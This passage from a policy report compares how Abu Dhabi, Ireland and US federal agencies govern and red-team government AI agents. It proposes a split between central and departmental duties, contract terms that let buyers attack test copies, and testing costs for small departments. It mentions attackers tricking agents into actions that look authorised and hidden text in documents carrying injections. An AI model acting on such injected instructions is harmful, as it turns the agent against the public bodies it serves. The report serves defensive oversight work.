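Abu Dhabi has chosen a central programme. *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (Khaleej Times, October 2026) reported that the emirate's Department of Government Enablement was putting more than 50 government entities under shared protections, including monitoring, auditing, guardrails and the ability to shut down a system that misbehaves. Najyb Al Maskari, who runs the department's cybersecurity operations, said the biggest danger was an attacker manipulating an agent into doing something that looks authorised. He also warned of significant problems when people build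 agents and then leave them running.

A central team can compare what agents do in different departments and quickly stop an agent without first working out who owns it. It also makes good use of scarce specialists. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) reports that its security operations centre already supports about 60,000 users.

This process is hard to scale. The same department is aiming for more than 1,000 agents across the public sector. If mapping and testing each one took two people two weeks, the first 1,000 would take 4,000 working weeks, or about 90 years of one person's time. New agents may also appear faster than they can be tested, because the Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a tool that lets every government employee build AI applications without writing code.

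A central tester also won't know which suppliers an entity owes money to, or why a particular payment looks odd. This will matter soon, because the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership in February that will bring AI into back offices, starting with procurement and human resources. Al Maskari told the newspaper that "we are securing all 50 entities", but the newspaper's report includes no results and doesn't mention threat mapping or red-teaming.

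In Ireland, each public body is responsible for its own AI. NCSC-IE describes its guidelines as advisory and leaves every security decision to the organisation concerned. Its checklist would give each system a named owner, involve the data's owners in its design, and require formal sign-off against criteria the body set before testing. This means the people who make decisions know the work, but every body has to find its own specialists, and an agent shared by two bodies could end up with two owners who each expect the other to act.

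The US federal government divides responsibility differently, among offices within each agency. According to an ATARC paper on one discussion, chief information officers used to be responsible for most of this work, but they now share it with data officers, privacy offices and new heads of AI. Participants described overlapping reviews, unclear routes for settling disagreements, and finished systems that an agency couldn't use because nobody had decided who could approve them. Because the paper covers only one discussion, it doesn't show how common these problems are.

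None of these sources measures whether one arrangement finds or fixes more weaknesses than another. A mixed model seems the most sensible, though this is an inference:

| Job | Central team | Department |
|---|---|---|
| **Register** | Keeps it and blocks unregistered agents | Reports its agents and their owners |
| **Mapping** | Supplies a trained person to run the workshop | Supplies the people who know the work, and owns the map |
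| **Testing** | Attacks the riskiest agents and shares its attacks | Runs the shared attacks on its other agents |
| **Repairs** | Tracks deadlines | Makes the repairs |
| **Access** | Can suspend any agent in an emergency | Decides on everyday access |

The central testers don't work for the people who built or bought the agent, which gives them the independence discussed in the previous section. The department still makes the decisions that require knowledge of its own work.

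The organisation should decide in advance who has the final say in two situations. If the central team suspends an agent that a department wants back, the decision should probably rest with someone outside that department. If an agent works across several departments, one executive above all of them should sign the access decision. Otherwise a mixed model could reproduce the American problem, in which many people can object to a decision but nobody has the authority to make it.

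### Contracts that let the buyer test

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. NCSC-IE advises public bodies to put their security requirements in the procurement specification, before they choose a vendor. Contracts should cover encryption, vulnerability disclosure, deadlines for reporting incidents, and limits on using the buyer's data to train models. The buyer and vendor should also agree how they will work together during an incident and name the contacts on each side.

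The checklist has a question about whether a red-team exercise or independent check has taken place, but no contract term entitling the buyer to carry one out. Without such a term, a department that attacks its own agent might breach the vendor's terms of service. In the public challenge to an email assistant described earlier, the owner had invited the attacks but still had a Google account suspended.

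Vendors have a fair reason to be wary. As ATARC points out, many customers may share the same underlying service, so a problem in one place could affect them all. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate copy to attack, and leave the live service alone unless the vendor agrees to a limited test. The following terms are inferences from the cases in earlier sections:

- a test copy with the same model, filters and settings as the live service, and written permission to attack it, including through emails and documents
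- notice before the vendor changes the model, with enough time to retest, except for urgent security repairs
- logs of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it changed
- deadlines for repairing findings, with a retest after each repair
- permission to share findings with other public bodies that use the same product
- the right to suspend the agent, and to leave the contract if a serious weakness stays open

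The second term is likely to cause the most argument, because vendors update models for all their customers at once. If a vendor won't delay an update, the buyer can switch the agent to read-only access until the buyer has repeated its tests. Updates can also undo a buyer's settings. In one of NCSC-IE's worked scenarios, a department checks every month that its opt-out from model training is still active, and buyers need to check an agent's permissions in the same way.

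A security certificate doesn't replace these terms. ATARC describes FedRAMP, the US scheme for approving cloud services, as a useful baseline that wasn't designed to evaluate how an AI system behaves.

A department with 40 staff won't get a large vendor to accept all these terms, but a central purchasing body negotiating for 50 departments might. Contract negotiation is therefore worth centralising, even in a government that leaves most other decisions to departments.

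### Cost and small departments

Nobody seems to have published the cost of taking an agent through a full cycle. For the invented cycle above, 50 working days would be plausible: six for the workshop, 12 for the rules and the test copy, 20 for the attacks and retests, eight for the repairs and four for the pilot. At $700 a day, the cycle would cost $35,000. Later cycles would be cheaper because the test copy and the attacks would already exist.

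If the agent saves a small department $30,000 a year, the first cycle costs more than a year of savings. Most of that cost comes from allowing the agent to order payments. If a person orders the payments and the agent only prepares them, the department can skip the pilot and most of the attacks. A department should therefore count the cost of testing when it decides whether to grant a permission.

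Skills may be a bigger obstacle than money. For its risk assessment, NCSC-IE offered a survey to 77 people representing Irish public bodies and received 12 replies, from eight departments and four agencies. Six named a lack of access to skilled staff as a challenge, and only one named budget or resources. Twelve replies are too few to generalise from, and the published results don't separate small bodies from large ones. Still, on this evidence, lending a department a tester for a week could help more than giving it the equivalent in cash.

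NCSC-IE wrote its guidelines partly for small bodies without AI security specialists, but neither of its two worked scenarios involves an agent that acts. They cover a browser assistant that can access only what staff give it, and a chatbot that answers questions about public services but can't decide anyone's entitlement. In the browser scenario, the department tells staff to upload only documents they have inspected in full, because hidden text could carry an injection, but that rule can't protect an agent that opens mail by itself.

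A small department could manage a shorter version, though this too is an inference. One person lists on a single page everything the agent reads, who can write to those sources, and what the agent can change. The department removes any permission that could cause a loss it couldn't absorb, then runs a set of attacks prepared by a central team or a larger department. Free software may make this easier. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit, can prepare, carry out and report attacks on agents.

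Finally, the department names someone who can switch the agent off, and has them practise doing it. A department that can't do this much should let the agent only draft emails and payment requests, and have a member of staff check and send them.
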